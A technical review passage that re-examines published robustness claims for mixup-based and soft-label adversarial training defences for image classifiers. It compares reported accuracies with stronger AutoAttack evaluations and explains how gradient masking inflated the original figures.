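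### A second implementation

Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, retrained AVmixup as a baseline for their own method, which perturbs different parts of an image by different amounts. They used the same architecture and reported results from the epoch with the highest PGD-20 accuracy.

| Dataset | Source of the AVmixup result | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
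|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| | Adachi and colleagues | 94.81% | 65.01% | 54.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lee and colleagues | 74.81% | 38.49% | 23.46% |
| | Adachi and colleagues | 71.42% | 27.05% | 19.80% |

On CIFAR-10, the new network did better on every measure, but it gained only 1.2 points under CW-20, compared with 6.8 under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, Adachi and colleagues could not reproduce the published results even after adapting the official CIFAR-10 code. Their PGD-20 figure is 11 points below the published one. Compared with the plain network in the original paper, their network is only 2 points better under PGD-20 and 3 points worse under CW-20. They still found a large gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but they could not reproduce most of the gain in robustness.

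Some of their other numbers look wrong. Their plain adversarially trained network had 50.80% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 but only 30.16% under CW-20, whereas the two attacks normally give similar results on such a network. In their transfer tests, AVmixup had 64.86% and 64.76% accuracy on examples made against other networks, almost the same as its 65.01% under direct attack, and their other networks also had similar accuracy under transferred and direct attacks. Transferred examples are usually much weaker, so these tests may not have been real transfers. The CW comparison and the transfer results are therefore weak evidence.

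One AVmixup ablation separates the effect of blending from that of soft labels. It uses blends of a clean image and its adversarial example as training inputs, which is AVmixup with γ = 1. With one-hot labels, clean accuracy was 89.60% and PGD-20 accuracy was 44.70%, compared with 85.83% and 50.80% for plain adversarial training. This is the trade-off expected from a weaker training attack. Adding labels with a randomly varying amount of smoothing raised clean accuracy to 93.97% and PGD-20 accuracy to 60.96%, so most of the apparent advantage came from the labels. Without a CW or AutoAttack result for these two networks, part of the 16-point gain in robust accuracy could be due to gradient masking. This concern doesn't apply to the 4.4-point gain in clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack.

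Adachi and colleagues also raised the perturbation limit of the test attack. Above the 8/255 used in training, the AVmixup network's accuracy fell sharply, and faster than the plain network's. They interpret this as overfitting to the training limit. The drop also follows from AVmixup's design, because its labels reduce the true class's lead as the perturbation grows and remove it at 16/255.

### Adding AVmixup to Feature Scatter

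If AVmixup fits its training attack too tightly, more varied adversarial examples should help. Lee and colleagues therefore combined it with Feature Scatter, a 2019 defence by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang that perturbs all the images in a batch together in a single step. On CIFAR-10, this produced the highest robustness figures in their paper:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
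|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 90.22% | 69.74% | 67.35% | 60.77% | 58.29% |
| Feature Scatter and AVmixup | 92.37% | 82.31% | 81.88% | 71.88% | 69.50% |

Robust accuracy of 82.31% at 92.37% clean accuracy would mean that PGD-20 changed the network's prediction on only about a tenth of the images. The ten-point difference between the PGD-20 and CW-20 accuracies shows that the 82.31% figure is too high.

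The combination uses γ = 1, so the vertex is the adversarial example itself, with λ₁ = 0.5 for the clean image and λ₂ = 0.7 for the adversarial one. The clean image therefore gets the softer label. This is unusual because a network that matched these labels would be more confident about the adversarial image than about the clean one.

This reverses the slope that an attacker follows. Cross-entropy is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, at the clean image and −ln 0.7, or 0.36, at the adversarial example used in training. Because the loss falls in the direction of the training perturbation, an attack that tries to raise it moves the opposite way. If the network continued the same trend in that opposite direction, the true class would still have a probability of 0.3 at the attack's limit, against 0.08 for each of the others, and the network would still classify the image correctly. The network might make an error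 in some third direction, but the slope at the clean image would not lead the attack there. With the original AVmixup labels, the slope has the normal sign because the true class's share falls from 1 to 0.55. This one-dimensional picture shows only how the labels could mislead an attack, since a real image has thousands of directions and the gradient depends on all of them.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 fits it well. All six networks below were trained with Feature Scatter and γ = 1, and only the labels differ:

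| True-class share, clean image | True-class share, adversarial image | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 93.07% | 53.42% | 56.72% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 92.82% | 57.67% | 55.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.25% | 71.55% | 63.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 92.37% | 82.31% | 71.88% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 92.11% | 78.70% | 62.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.94% | 74.43% | 62.87% |

The three networks with a softer label on the clean image have the highest accuracy under PGD-20, followed by the one with equal labels and then the two with a softer label on the adversarial image. Under CW-20, two of the top three are no better than the network with equal labels. Putting more probability on the true class for adversarial images may bring some real robustness, but it is hard to believe that raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 25 points while clean accuracy changes by less than half a point.

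A more direct sign of gradient masking appears when γ is larger. With labels of 0.5 and 0.7 and γ = 2, the network had 95.20% accuracy on clean images, 95.86% under FGSM and 52.87% under PGD-20. The FGSM perturbation, which is meant to raise the loss, made the network slightly more accurate. The same happened with the CIFAR-100 version of the combination at γ = 1.5, which had 78.62% accuracy on clean images and 78.92% under FGSM. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tight fit they inferred from their noise experiment, since a larger γ moves the average training image further from the clean one. The reversed labels would have the same effect.

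### Stronger attacks

Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for AVmixup, alone or with Feature Scatter, or an attack designed specifically against it. In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) objected that AVmixup does not use the space between different images, but they did not include it among the baselines they tested with AutoAttack, which were other mixup schemes.

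The closest thing to an independent evaluation is *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), which studies label smoothing as a cause of gradient masking in adversarial training. It introduces an attack that uses a second network to find useful directions when the target's own gradients are poor. One of the defences it tests is called only "AvMix", but the description mentions labels between 0.5 and 0.7 and a single-step training attack, which match the combination with Feature Scatter. The last column gives its results, next to the figures that Lee and colleagues reported for that combination:

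| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | CW-100 | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.37% | 81.88% | 69.50% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.62% | 46.29% | 31.22% | 1.9% |
| SVHN | 96.07% | 70.24% | 62.01% | 36.0% |

The guided attack took fewer steps than PGD-100 and found far more errors, so most of the original attacks' failures came from poor search directions. Almost no robustness remained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% would still be respectable for a network with such high clean accuracy, but it is only an upper bound, and the CIFAR-100 result gives little reason to expect it to hold under further attacks.

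*Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Bae and Yoon, 2021), co-written by two of AVmixup's three inventors, found that label smoothing combined with Gaussian noise does not make a network more robust. Under the paper's stricter evaluation, the measured accuracy of some defences fell by up to 32%.

This evidence doesn't show that AVmixup without Feature Scatter fails as badly. Its labels correctly become less confident as inputs move from the clean example toward the adversarial vertex, its training examples come from a ten-step attack, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was only 4.6 points lower under CW-20 than under PGD-20. The published CW-20 results do show that the original networks' robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 53.63% on CIFAR-10 and 23.46% on CIFAR-100.

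We can only guess how far below that ceiling AVmixup's accuracy would fall under AutoAttack. The plain ResNet-18 in Pang and colleagues' smoothing experiment was 2 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under a 1,000-step CW attack. A similar drop would leave AVmixup at about 51% on CIFAR-10, roughly level with a well-tuned plain network but with much higher clean accuracy, which would be a real advance. However, the WideResNet that Chen and colleagues trained with interpolated adversarial training was 38 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under a 30-step CW attack. Like AVmixup, it combined interpolated images with soft labels and had clean accuracy close to that of an ordinary network.

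## Methods that perturb the label along with the image

Feature Scatter, which Lee and colleagues combined with AVmixup, is one of three related defences that train on one-step attacks and very soft labels. The other two are bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation training, and Haichao Zhang co-wrote all three papers. The papers reported robust accuracies of 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 90% to 93%. AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracies to between 27% and 37%, lower than plain adversarial training achieves.

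### Bilateral adversarial training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, measured the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the image for two CIFAR-10 networks. It averaged 395 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They hypothesised that small gradients make a network robust, and looked for a way to get them with less computation than multi-step PGD.

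Their method changes both the image x and the label y. For small changes, a first-order expansion gives the approximate bound

$$L(x',y')\ \lesssim\ L(x,y)+\varepsilon_x\|\nabla_x L\|_1+\varepsilon_y\|\nabla_y L\|_1$$

where ε_x is the usual perturbation limit and ε_y is the largest change allowed to any entry of the label. Training on the worst x′ and y′ should therefore shrink both gradients.

For each image, training goes through four steps:

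1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the limit, which gives a starting point x⁰.
2. Find the most confusing class, meaning the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability, and take one full-sized step towards it: x′ = Π(x⁰ − ε_x sgn ∇ₓL(x⁰, y_MC)).
3. Build a perturbed label y′ from the network's current probabilities.
4. Update the weights on x′ and y′ only.

The random start and the target class guard against label leaking, a known problem with one-step attacks. A perturbation computed from the true label can contain a pattern that identifies that label, so the network learns to classify by the perturbation instead of the image content. A network that Wang and Zhang trained on plain FGSM examples classified 99.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 55.2% of clean ones, and 7-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. With both precautions, accuracy was 89.9% on clean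 images and 48.4% under 7-step PGD.

The third step treats the label as something to attack. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, cross-entropy changes at the rate v_k = −log p_k as the label's share for that class grows. The loss therefore rises most when the label moves towards the classes that the network considers least likely. With K classes, the true class keeps 1 − ε_y and each wrong class gets

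$$y'_k=\frac{\varepsilon_y}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k-v_{MC}+\gamma}{\bar v-v_{MC}+\gamma}$$

where v_MC belongs to the most confusing class, v̄ is the average over the wrong classes and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The method makes ε_y as large as it can while keeping the true class's share at least β times the largest wrong share. On CIFAR-10, β is 9.

If the network gives 0.6 to the true class, 0.2 to the most confusing wrong class and 0.025 to each of the other eight, the formula puts 0.53 on the true class, 0.0003 on the most confusing class and 0.059 on each of the rest. If all nine wrong classes were equally probable, the formula would give the same label as ordinary label smoothing, with 0.5 on the true class and 0.056 on each of the others.

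The label moves probability from the wrong classes the network rates as more likely to those it rates as less likely, so training should tend to even out the network's probabilities for the wrong classes. Nearly equal probabilities for these classes also mislead a cross-entropy attack on a heavily smoothed network, because the attack then follows an average over all of them.

Wang and Zhang tested the effect of the labels separately, using a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

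| Training attack | Labels | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | One-hot | 89.9% | 43.4% |
| One step | Smoothed | 91.1% | 53.3% |
| One step | Perturbed | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Seven steps | One-hot | 88.0% | 47.6% |
| Seven steps | Perturbed | 86.8% | 53.2% |

Changing the labels raised the one-step network's accuracy under PGD-20 by 12 points, of which 10 came from plain smoothing and only 2 from the adversarial part of the label. All these figures come from cross-entropy attacks, which soft labels can weaken.

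Two other results look suspicious in hindsight. First, networks trained with a limit of 4/255 did better against attacks at 8/255 than networks trained with a limit of 8/255, whereas plain adversarial training normally gives the opposite result. With a longer training schedule, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 66.9% for the 4/255 networks and 57.5% for the 8/255 networks. Second, robustness did not improve on CIFAR-100, where bilateral training with a limit of 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 61.9% to 68.7% but lowered accuracy under a 100-step CW attack from 24.5% to 20.6%.

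### Feature Scatter

A year later, the same two researchers removed the label from the training attack in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019). They argued that a label-guided attack pushes every image towards the nearest class boundary, which distorts the natural arrangement of the training images and makes label leaking more likely. Their method, Feature Scatter, instead perturbs a whole batch at once to move the network's outputs for the perturbed images, as a group, away from its outputs for the clean ones.

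Measuring how far apart two groups are requires a way to match their members. Feature Scatter uses an optimal-transport distance, the lowest total cost of turning one set of points into another:

$$D=\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c(x_i,x'_j),\qquad c(x_i,x'_j)=1-\frac{f(x_i)^\top f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}$$

Here f gives the network's logits, and c is small when two outputs point in similar directions. T_ij is the amount of clean image i's weight that the plan assigns to perturbed image j. With equal weights in a batch of n images, each row and column of T sums to 1/n.

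In a batch of two images, each perturbed image might be 0.3 from its own clean version but only 0.2 from the other clean image. Matching each perturbed image with its own clean version gives an average distance of 0.3, and swapping the matches gives 0.2, so D is the smaller value, 0.2. Making the two images trade places therefore does little to increase D, and an attack has to move both away from the region that the clean images occupy.

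In each training step, Feature Scatter starts every image at a random point within 8/255, approximates the optimal matching with the Sinkhorn algorithm, and takes one full-sized step that increases D. It then trains on the perturbed images with a label-smoothing strength of 0.5, which leaves about half the probability on the true class. The smoothed labels are fixed in advance, so Feature Scatter does not perturb them adversarially.

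Zhang and Wang reported these results for a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| | Feature Scatter | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 59.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| | Feature Scatter | 73.9% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 34.6% | 30.6% |
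| SVHN | Adversarial | 93.9% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| | Feature Scatter | 96.2% | 62.9% | 52.0% | 61.3% | 50.8% |

Feature Scatter's results depend on the attack, while the plain networks' results barely do. With 100 steps, switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered Feature Scatter's result by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 16 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the loss mattered little, but going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered its result by 11 points.

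In one control experiment, Zhang and Wang replaced the scattered perturbations with random ones and kept every other setting, including the soft labels. The resulting network never trained on an adversarial example, yet it had 29.9% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered this to 18.3%. Some of this accuracy is probably the same false robustness that Shafahi and colleagues got from label smoothing and noise. Feature Scatter's own figures may include a similar amount, a possibility Zhang and Wang seem not to have noticed.

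They also replaced the optimal-transport matching with a comparison of each perturbed image to only its own clean version. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 57.5% under PGD-20 and from 62.4% to 52.4% under CW-20. Zhang and Wang concluded that the matching matters. Since both attacks later turned out to overstate the full method's robustness by a wide margin, we can't tell from these results whether optimal transport adds any real robustness.

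### Adversarial interpolation training

Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation training (2020) goes back to changing the label for each image. It pairs an image xᵢ with another image xⱼ from the batch and takes one step, from a random start, that brings the network's features for xᵢ closer to those for xⱼ. The perturbation limit still applies, so a cat picture pushed towards a dog picture still looks like a cat:

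$$x'_i=\Pi\big(x_i^0-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla c(x_i^0,x_j)\big),\qquad y'_i=(1-\varepsilon_y)\,y_i+\varepsilon_y\,\frac{1-y_j}{K-1}$$

The distance c is a cosine distance between features, as in Feature Scatter. Despite the name, the label differs from a mixup label because the formula spreads the share ε_y over every class except "dog", while mixup would give "dog" some probability. With ten classes and ε_y = 0.5, the label puts 0.56 on cat, nothing on dog and 0.056 on each of the other eight classes.

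The image and the label therefore move in opposite directions, much as in bilateral training, where the image moves towards the most confusing class and the label assigns that class almost no probability. In both methods the network learns to treat a slight resemblance to another class as evidence against that class. This might make the network robust to such perturbations, or it might only distort the loss surface so that an attack starting from the clean image moves in the wrong direction.

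### The results attack by attack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks from all three methods, including two versions of bilateral training. The table gives each network's accuracy under each of the four component attacks at 8/255, with Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarially trained network for comparison.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
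|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature Scatter | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral, first network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

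For the plain network, accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other. For the others, accuracy is 25 to 40 points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under the targeted margin attack. Adversarial interpolation has the second-largest gap, with 71.40% under the cross-entropy attack and 37.54% under the targeted margin attack.

Those attacks differed in both their loss and their use of targets, and a separate comparison by Croce and Hein helps to distinguish the two effects. An untargeted version of the margin attack left the adversarial interpolation network with 49.40% accuracy. Switching to the margin loss therefore lowered accuracy by about 22 points, though this attack also used five random restarts, which may account for some of the drop. Trying nine target classes in turn lowered it by another 12 points, but lowered the plain network's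 accuracy by less than 2. One would expect this difference if soft labels leave the wrong classes nearly tied.

The reported ranking of the methods also did not hold under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation had a reported 8-point lead over Feature Scatter, but the two are level. The second bilateral network had a reported 8-point lead over the first, but it is 2 points behind. The apparent progress from one network to the next therefore mostly reflected how badly the usual attacks failed.

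The results also count against the hypothesis behind bilateral training, that small gradients mean robustness. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang found that their networks' average squared gradient was less than half that of plain adversarially trained ones, but the two bilateral networks that Croce and Hein tested were 15 and 17 points less robust. Wang and Zhang had argued that attacks fail when gradients are tiny, but that is true even when there are adversarial examples nearby that a better attack could find. They did concede that gradient size alone can't rank adversarially trained networks.

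### Better starting points

Liu and colleagues tested two of the three methods with Adaptive Auto Attack, which learns good starting directions for each network. It left Feature Scatter with 36.31% robust accuracy and adversarial interpolation with 36.21%, each within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result. Because the two attacks use quite different search strategies, their similar results make a further large fall less likely, though both figures are still upper bounds.

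Their experiments add a second reason why ordinary attacks fail, which is their choice of starting points. All the experiments used a margin loss, which rules out the misleading average in cross-entropy, but ordinary PGD still left Feature Scatter with 52.98% accuracy. Adding the learned starting points, with the same number of iterations, lowered this to 38.08%. The same change made a difference of only 0.4 points on one of the other defences.

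To find those starting points, the attack first moves the image in a random direction in logit space and records which directions led to a successful adversarial example. Later attempts favour directions with the same sign as the successful ones. When Liu and colleagues reversed the learned directions, accuracy on the adversarial interpolation network was 55.47%, compared with 40.01% without the reversal. For most of the defences they tested, the reversal changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

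Liu and colleagues examined the successful directions for eleven defences, including these two. For some of the eleven, a good starting move raised the score of the true class or lowered the score of the class that the network eventually predicted. An attack normally does the opposite. They suggest gradient masking as a possible reason, since an image may have to move away from the boundary at first to reach a region where the gradient is useful.

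### Why black-box checks missed it

In the two early papers, Wang and Zhang, and later Zhang and Wang, checked for gradient masking by making adversarial examples on other networks and transferring them to their own. Examples made against an undefended network left the bilateral network with 88.8% accuracy and Feature Scatter with 89.0%. Examples made against a second network trained in the same way left them with 71.0% and 81.6%, respectively. Both networks passed the check because the transferred examples were all weaker than direct attacks, as expected when gradients are not masked.

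This check catches only networks with hardly any robustness. Examples made against an undefended network exploit its particular weaknesses, and most of them have no effect on even a moderately robust network. Fu and colleagues' smoothing-only network failed the same test, with 8% accuracy, because it was defenceless. Making the examples on a second network of the same kind doesn't help either, because PGD has to follow that network's misleading gradients.

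Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but anyone who had run it as an independent check would probably also have taken its results as confirmation of the reported accuracies. It left the adversarial interpolation network with 66.88%, compared with a reported 68.7%, and Feature Scatter with 59.12%, compared with a reported 60.6%.

Square Attack, a random search with a limited number of queries, is weak even on a sound network, and on Mądry and colleagues' network it leaves accuracy 9 points higher than AutoAttack does. If it beats a white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack, and if it only comes close, both may be failing. On Feature Scatter and adversarial interpolation, Square Attack left accuracy about 5 points lower than APGD-CE did, which was a slight warning. On the first bilateral network it left accuracy 5 points higher, so the comparison would not have revealed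 a problem there.

None of the authors appears to have published a reply or a correction. On the method's project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) still cite the black-box results as proof of "model improvement instead of gradient masking". Their released code, which includes a reference CIFAR-10 network, has no note about later tests, and neither does the code page for adversarial interpolation, *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*. The updates on Haichao Zhang's home page run to August 2025 and list the code releases for Feature Scatter and bilateral training, but no correction.

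### Where the three methods really stand

The claim on the project page is partly right. In Zhang and Wang's tests, an ordinary network had 95.6% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy after ten PGD steps, so 36% under a much stronger attack is a large improvement. Fu and colleagues' network, trained with heavy label smoothing but no adversarial examples, had 0.15% accuracy under attack. The one-step perturbations in these three methods evidently added robustness that soft labels alone could not.

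Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network, the methods gain clean accuracy and lose robust accuracy under AutoAttack as follows:

| Method | Clean accuracy gained | Robust accuracy lost | Robust points lost per clean point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 2.8 points | 7.4 points | 2.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 3.1 points | 7.6 points | 2.4 |
| Bilateral, first network | 5.7 points | 14.7 points | 2.6 |
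| Bilateral, second network | 5.7 points | 17.1 points | 3.0 |

Simpler remedies do better than Feature Scatter. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' tests on a WideResNet, friendly adversarial training, which only weakens the training attack, had 89.65% clean accuracy and 44.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. Feature Scatter has almost the same clean accuracy but is 8 points less robust. Wang, Mo and colleagues' plain baseline was about 2 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, so the gap is about 6 points after adjusting for the baselines. Even the half-half loss reduced robustness far less in the same tests.

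A fair comparison for bilateral training is harder to find, because few robust networks reach 92.8% clean accuracy. The nearest is Balaji and colleagues' WideResNet, trained with a separate perturbation limit for each image, which had 92.62% clean accuracy and 41.11% accuracy under PGD-1000. AutoAttack would presumably lower the PGD-1000 figure, but it would have to fall by about 12 points to match the better of the two bilateral networks.

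All three methods need only one attack step per batch, which could explain some of their loss of robustness, but not this much. Croce and Hein also tested a network from Eric Wong and colleagues' fast adversarial training, another one-step method, and it had 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was only 83.34%, so it trades off clean accuracy and robustness differently, but it shows that a one-step attack can train a network nearly as robust as Mądry and colleagues'.

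## Interpolation redesigned for robustness

Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) uses ordinary mixup, but later methods change the interpolation. Some choose which images to blend, some attack the blended image, and the newest interpolate only between versions of a single image. Most aim more at robustness than at clean accuracy. In the papers that introduced these methods and tested them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy typically rose by one to three points, while clean accuracy rose by less than a point or fell.

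### Guided interpolation

Chen and colleagues object to the gradual change between classes that mixup teaches, but they still wanted blended images because they think adversarial training runs short of useful training images. They call a training image attackable if PGD currently makes the network misclassify it. In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the share of attackable images dropped rapidly after the learning rate was cut at epoch 30, just as robust test accuracy began to fall.

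This may not be the cause of robust overfitting. A network that memorises its training images becomes harder to attack on them, so the shrinking share could be a symptom. Either way, guided interpolation tries to replenish the supply:

1. During each epoch, PGD attacks the original images, and the method records those on which it succeeds.
2. In the next epoch, the method blends random pairs of the recorded images half and half, along with their labels.
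3. PGD attacks each finished blend, using the blended label.
4. The network trains on batches of 64 attacked originals and 64 attacked blends.

The main experiments use only original images for the first 30 of 60 epochs, when plenty of them are still attackable.

Fixing the mixing weight at one half answers the objection to mixup, because it sets a target only at the midpoint between two images. The network can keep its prediction constant on either side and switch abruptly. Of the weights that Chen and colleagues tried, one half gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20. Attacks made the network predict a class that belonged to neither image for about 90% of the guided blends, a much higher share than with random mixup.

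These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, for the best checkpoint of each network:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-30 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 81.72% | 51.05% | 49.86% | 47.25% |
| | Guided interpolation | 81.59% | 53.57% | 50.07% | 47.91% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial | 86.73% | 53.66% | 53.66% | 50.96% |
| | Guided interpolation | 86.49% | 55.92% | 53.99% | 51.92% |

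AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.7 and 1.0 points, and clean accuracy falls slightly. The gains measured with PGD-20 are more than twice as large. Half of each batch has blended labels, most of them soft, so PGD-20, which uses the cross-entropy loss, may again overstate the network's robustness. On SVHN, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, robust accuracy rises by 3.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.2 under the CW attack.

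The method reduces robust overfitting but does not prevent it. At the last epoch, the ResNet-18 had 45.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.28% for plain adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

Chen and colleagues also added guided interpolation to other training methods. With TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 52.54% to 53.37% and clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 83.64%. With a fast one-step method, robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but fell by 1.8 under AutoAttack. In another ResNet-18 experiment, they replaced the PGD training attack with a CW attack. PGD-20 accuracy rose by 6 points to 59.65%, while CW accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The drop under CW suggests that the PGD-20 figure is misleading, though they call this variant promising.

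### Mixing before or after the attack

Guided interpolation mixes images first and attacks the blend, whereas IAT attacks the images first and then mixes them. In IAT's blends, perturbations with opposite signs partly cancel. The blended perturbation has an average size of 6 levels per pixel if PGD moves every pixel by the full 8 levels, the signs in the two images are unrelated, and the blending weight is uniformly random. An attack on the blend itself can use all 8. Attacking first should therefore act somewhat like training with a smaller perturbation limit.

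Bunk and colleagues compared the two orders using a PreActResNet-18 trained with α = 0.5 and no clean images. On CIFAR-10 they ran a version of AutoAttack with fewer steps, which came within 0.1 points of the full version on the one network where they checked. On CIFAR-100 they used only PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
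| Adversarial, no mixing | 83.3% | 47.3% | 56.7% | 24.9% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 46.6% | 55.7% | 27.2% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 47.1% | 50.3% | 28.5% |

On CIFAR-10, mixing first gives 0.5 points more robust accuracy and 4.0 points less clean accuracy than attacking first, which is the pattern expected from a stronger training attack. Neither order beats plain adversarial training on either measure. Both orders seem to help on CIFAR-100, but the gain was measured only with PGD, so soft labels could account for some of it.

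The order of mixing and attacking therefore does not determine whether training preserves robustness. Attacking first lost only 0.7 points here, while IAT, which uses the same order, lost 3.4 to 39.5 points under AutoAttack. The main difference is that IAT also trains on blends of clean images. IAT's gain in clean accuracy does not appear here either, so both that gain and most of the robustness loss probably depend on the clean half of the batch. The original version of IAT also mixed more strongly, with α = 1, which may explain part of the difference in robustness.

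Mixing before the attack and mixing after it also gave almost identical AutoAttack results in the experiments of Lau and colleagues, though their blends were very weak. The order had a more visible effect on robust overfitting. Without mixing, robust accuracy under PGD declined after the learning rate dropped. Mixing after the attack reduced this decline slightly, and mixing before the attack prevented it.

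### Attacking through the blend

Bunk and colleagues' own method, adversarially optimized mixup, combines the two steps. It gives each image its own perturbation and chooses both perturbations to raise the loss at the blend:

$$x'=\lambda(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j)$$

Each PGD step computes the gradient at x′ and passes it back through the blend to δᵢ and δⱼ, which both stay within 8/255. It adjusts λ the same way, between 0.65 and 1. The attack can then move the blend along the line between the two images as well as change its pixels, searching for points where the prediction differs most from the blended label.

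They argue that moving both endpoints lets the attack reach worse points than it could by perturbing a finished blend, but this is not true for a fixed λ. The combined perturbation λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ can then take any value within 8/255 and none outside it, the same range as an attack on the finished blend. The attack has more room only because it can also adjust λ.

They tested four versions on CIFAR-10. The program pairs the batch with a shuffled copy of itself, so each image belongs to two blends. In the "shared" versions, each image has a single perturbation that is a compromise between its two blends.

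| Blending weight | Perturbations | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Shared | 82.3% | 51.1% | 47.6% |
| Fixed | Separate | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Adjustable | Shared | 81.6% | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| Adjustable | Separate | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

With a fixed weight and separate perturbations, the method was still 1.1 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than mixing first. Since the two attacks can reach the same points, the difference presumably comes from chance or a detail such as the random start.

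Compared with plain adversarial training, the full method gains 1.4 points under AutoAttack and loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy, or 2.5 clean points for each robust point. Bunk and colleagues expected some loss because they were building a stronger training attack. Other ways of gaining robustness lose more clean accuracy per robust point on a ResNet-18. When Lau and colleagues doubled the training limit to 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.71% to 47.32% and clean accuracy fell from 84.15% to 68.91%, a loss of nearly 6 clean points per robust point. In the tests Wang and colleagues ran for *Robust Alignment*, switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES lost 3.7 clean points per robust point. The training settings differ, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

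On a WideResNet-34, adversarially optimized mixup raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.99% to 52.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.20% to 85.11%. The gain is small but looks real, because Square Attack found almost no errors that the three gradient-based attacks had missed.

Bunk and colleagues also worried that a perturbation might push an image towards its partner and make the blended label wrong. They corrected the label according to where the blend lay between the two attacked images, but this changed AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.05 points. An image has thousands of dimensions, so a perturbation rarely points towards another particular image.

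### Target classes, image codes and text

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, wanted robustness to blur, fog and other ordinary corruptions as well as to attacks. Their method, M-TLAT, mixes two images, picks a random target class, and takes one FGSM step of size ε towards that class. The target then gets a share of the label:

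$$\tilde y=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_{\text{mix}}+\varepsilon\,y_{\text{target}}$$

If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the attack moves each pixel by 0.04 of its range towards "frog", M-TLAT changes the label to 67.2% cat, 28.8% dog and 4% frog. Bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation training instead give the target class almost no probability. M-TLAT's labels at least change in the same direction as the image. Each M-TLAT training step also includes unattacked mixup images.

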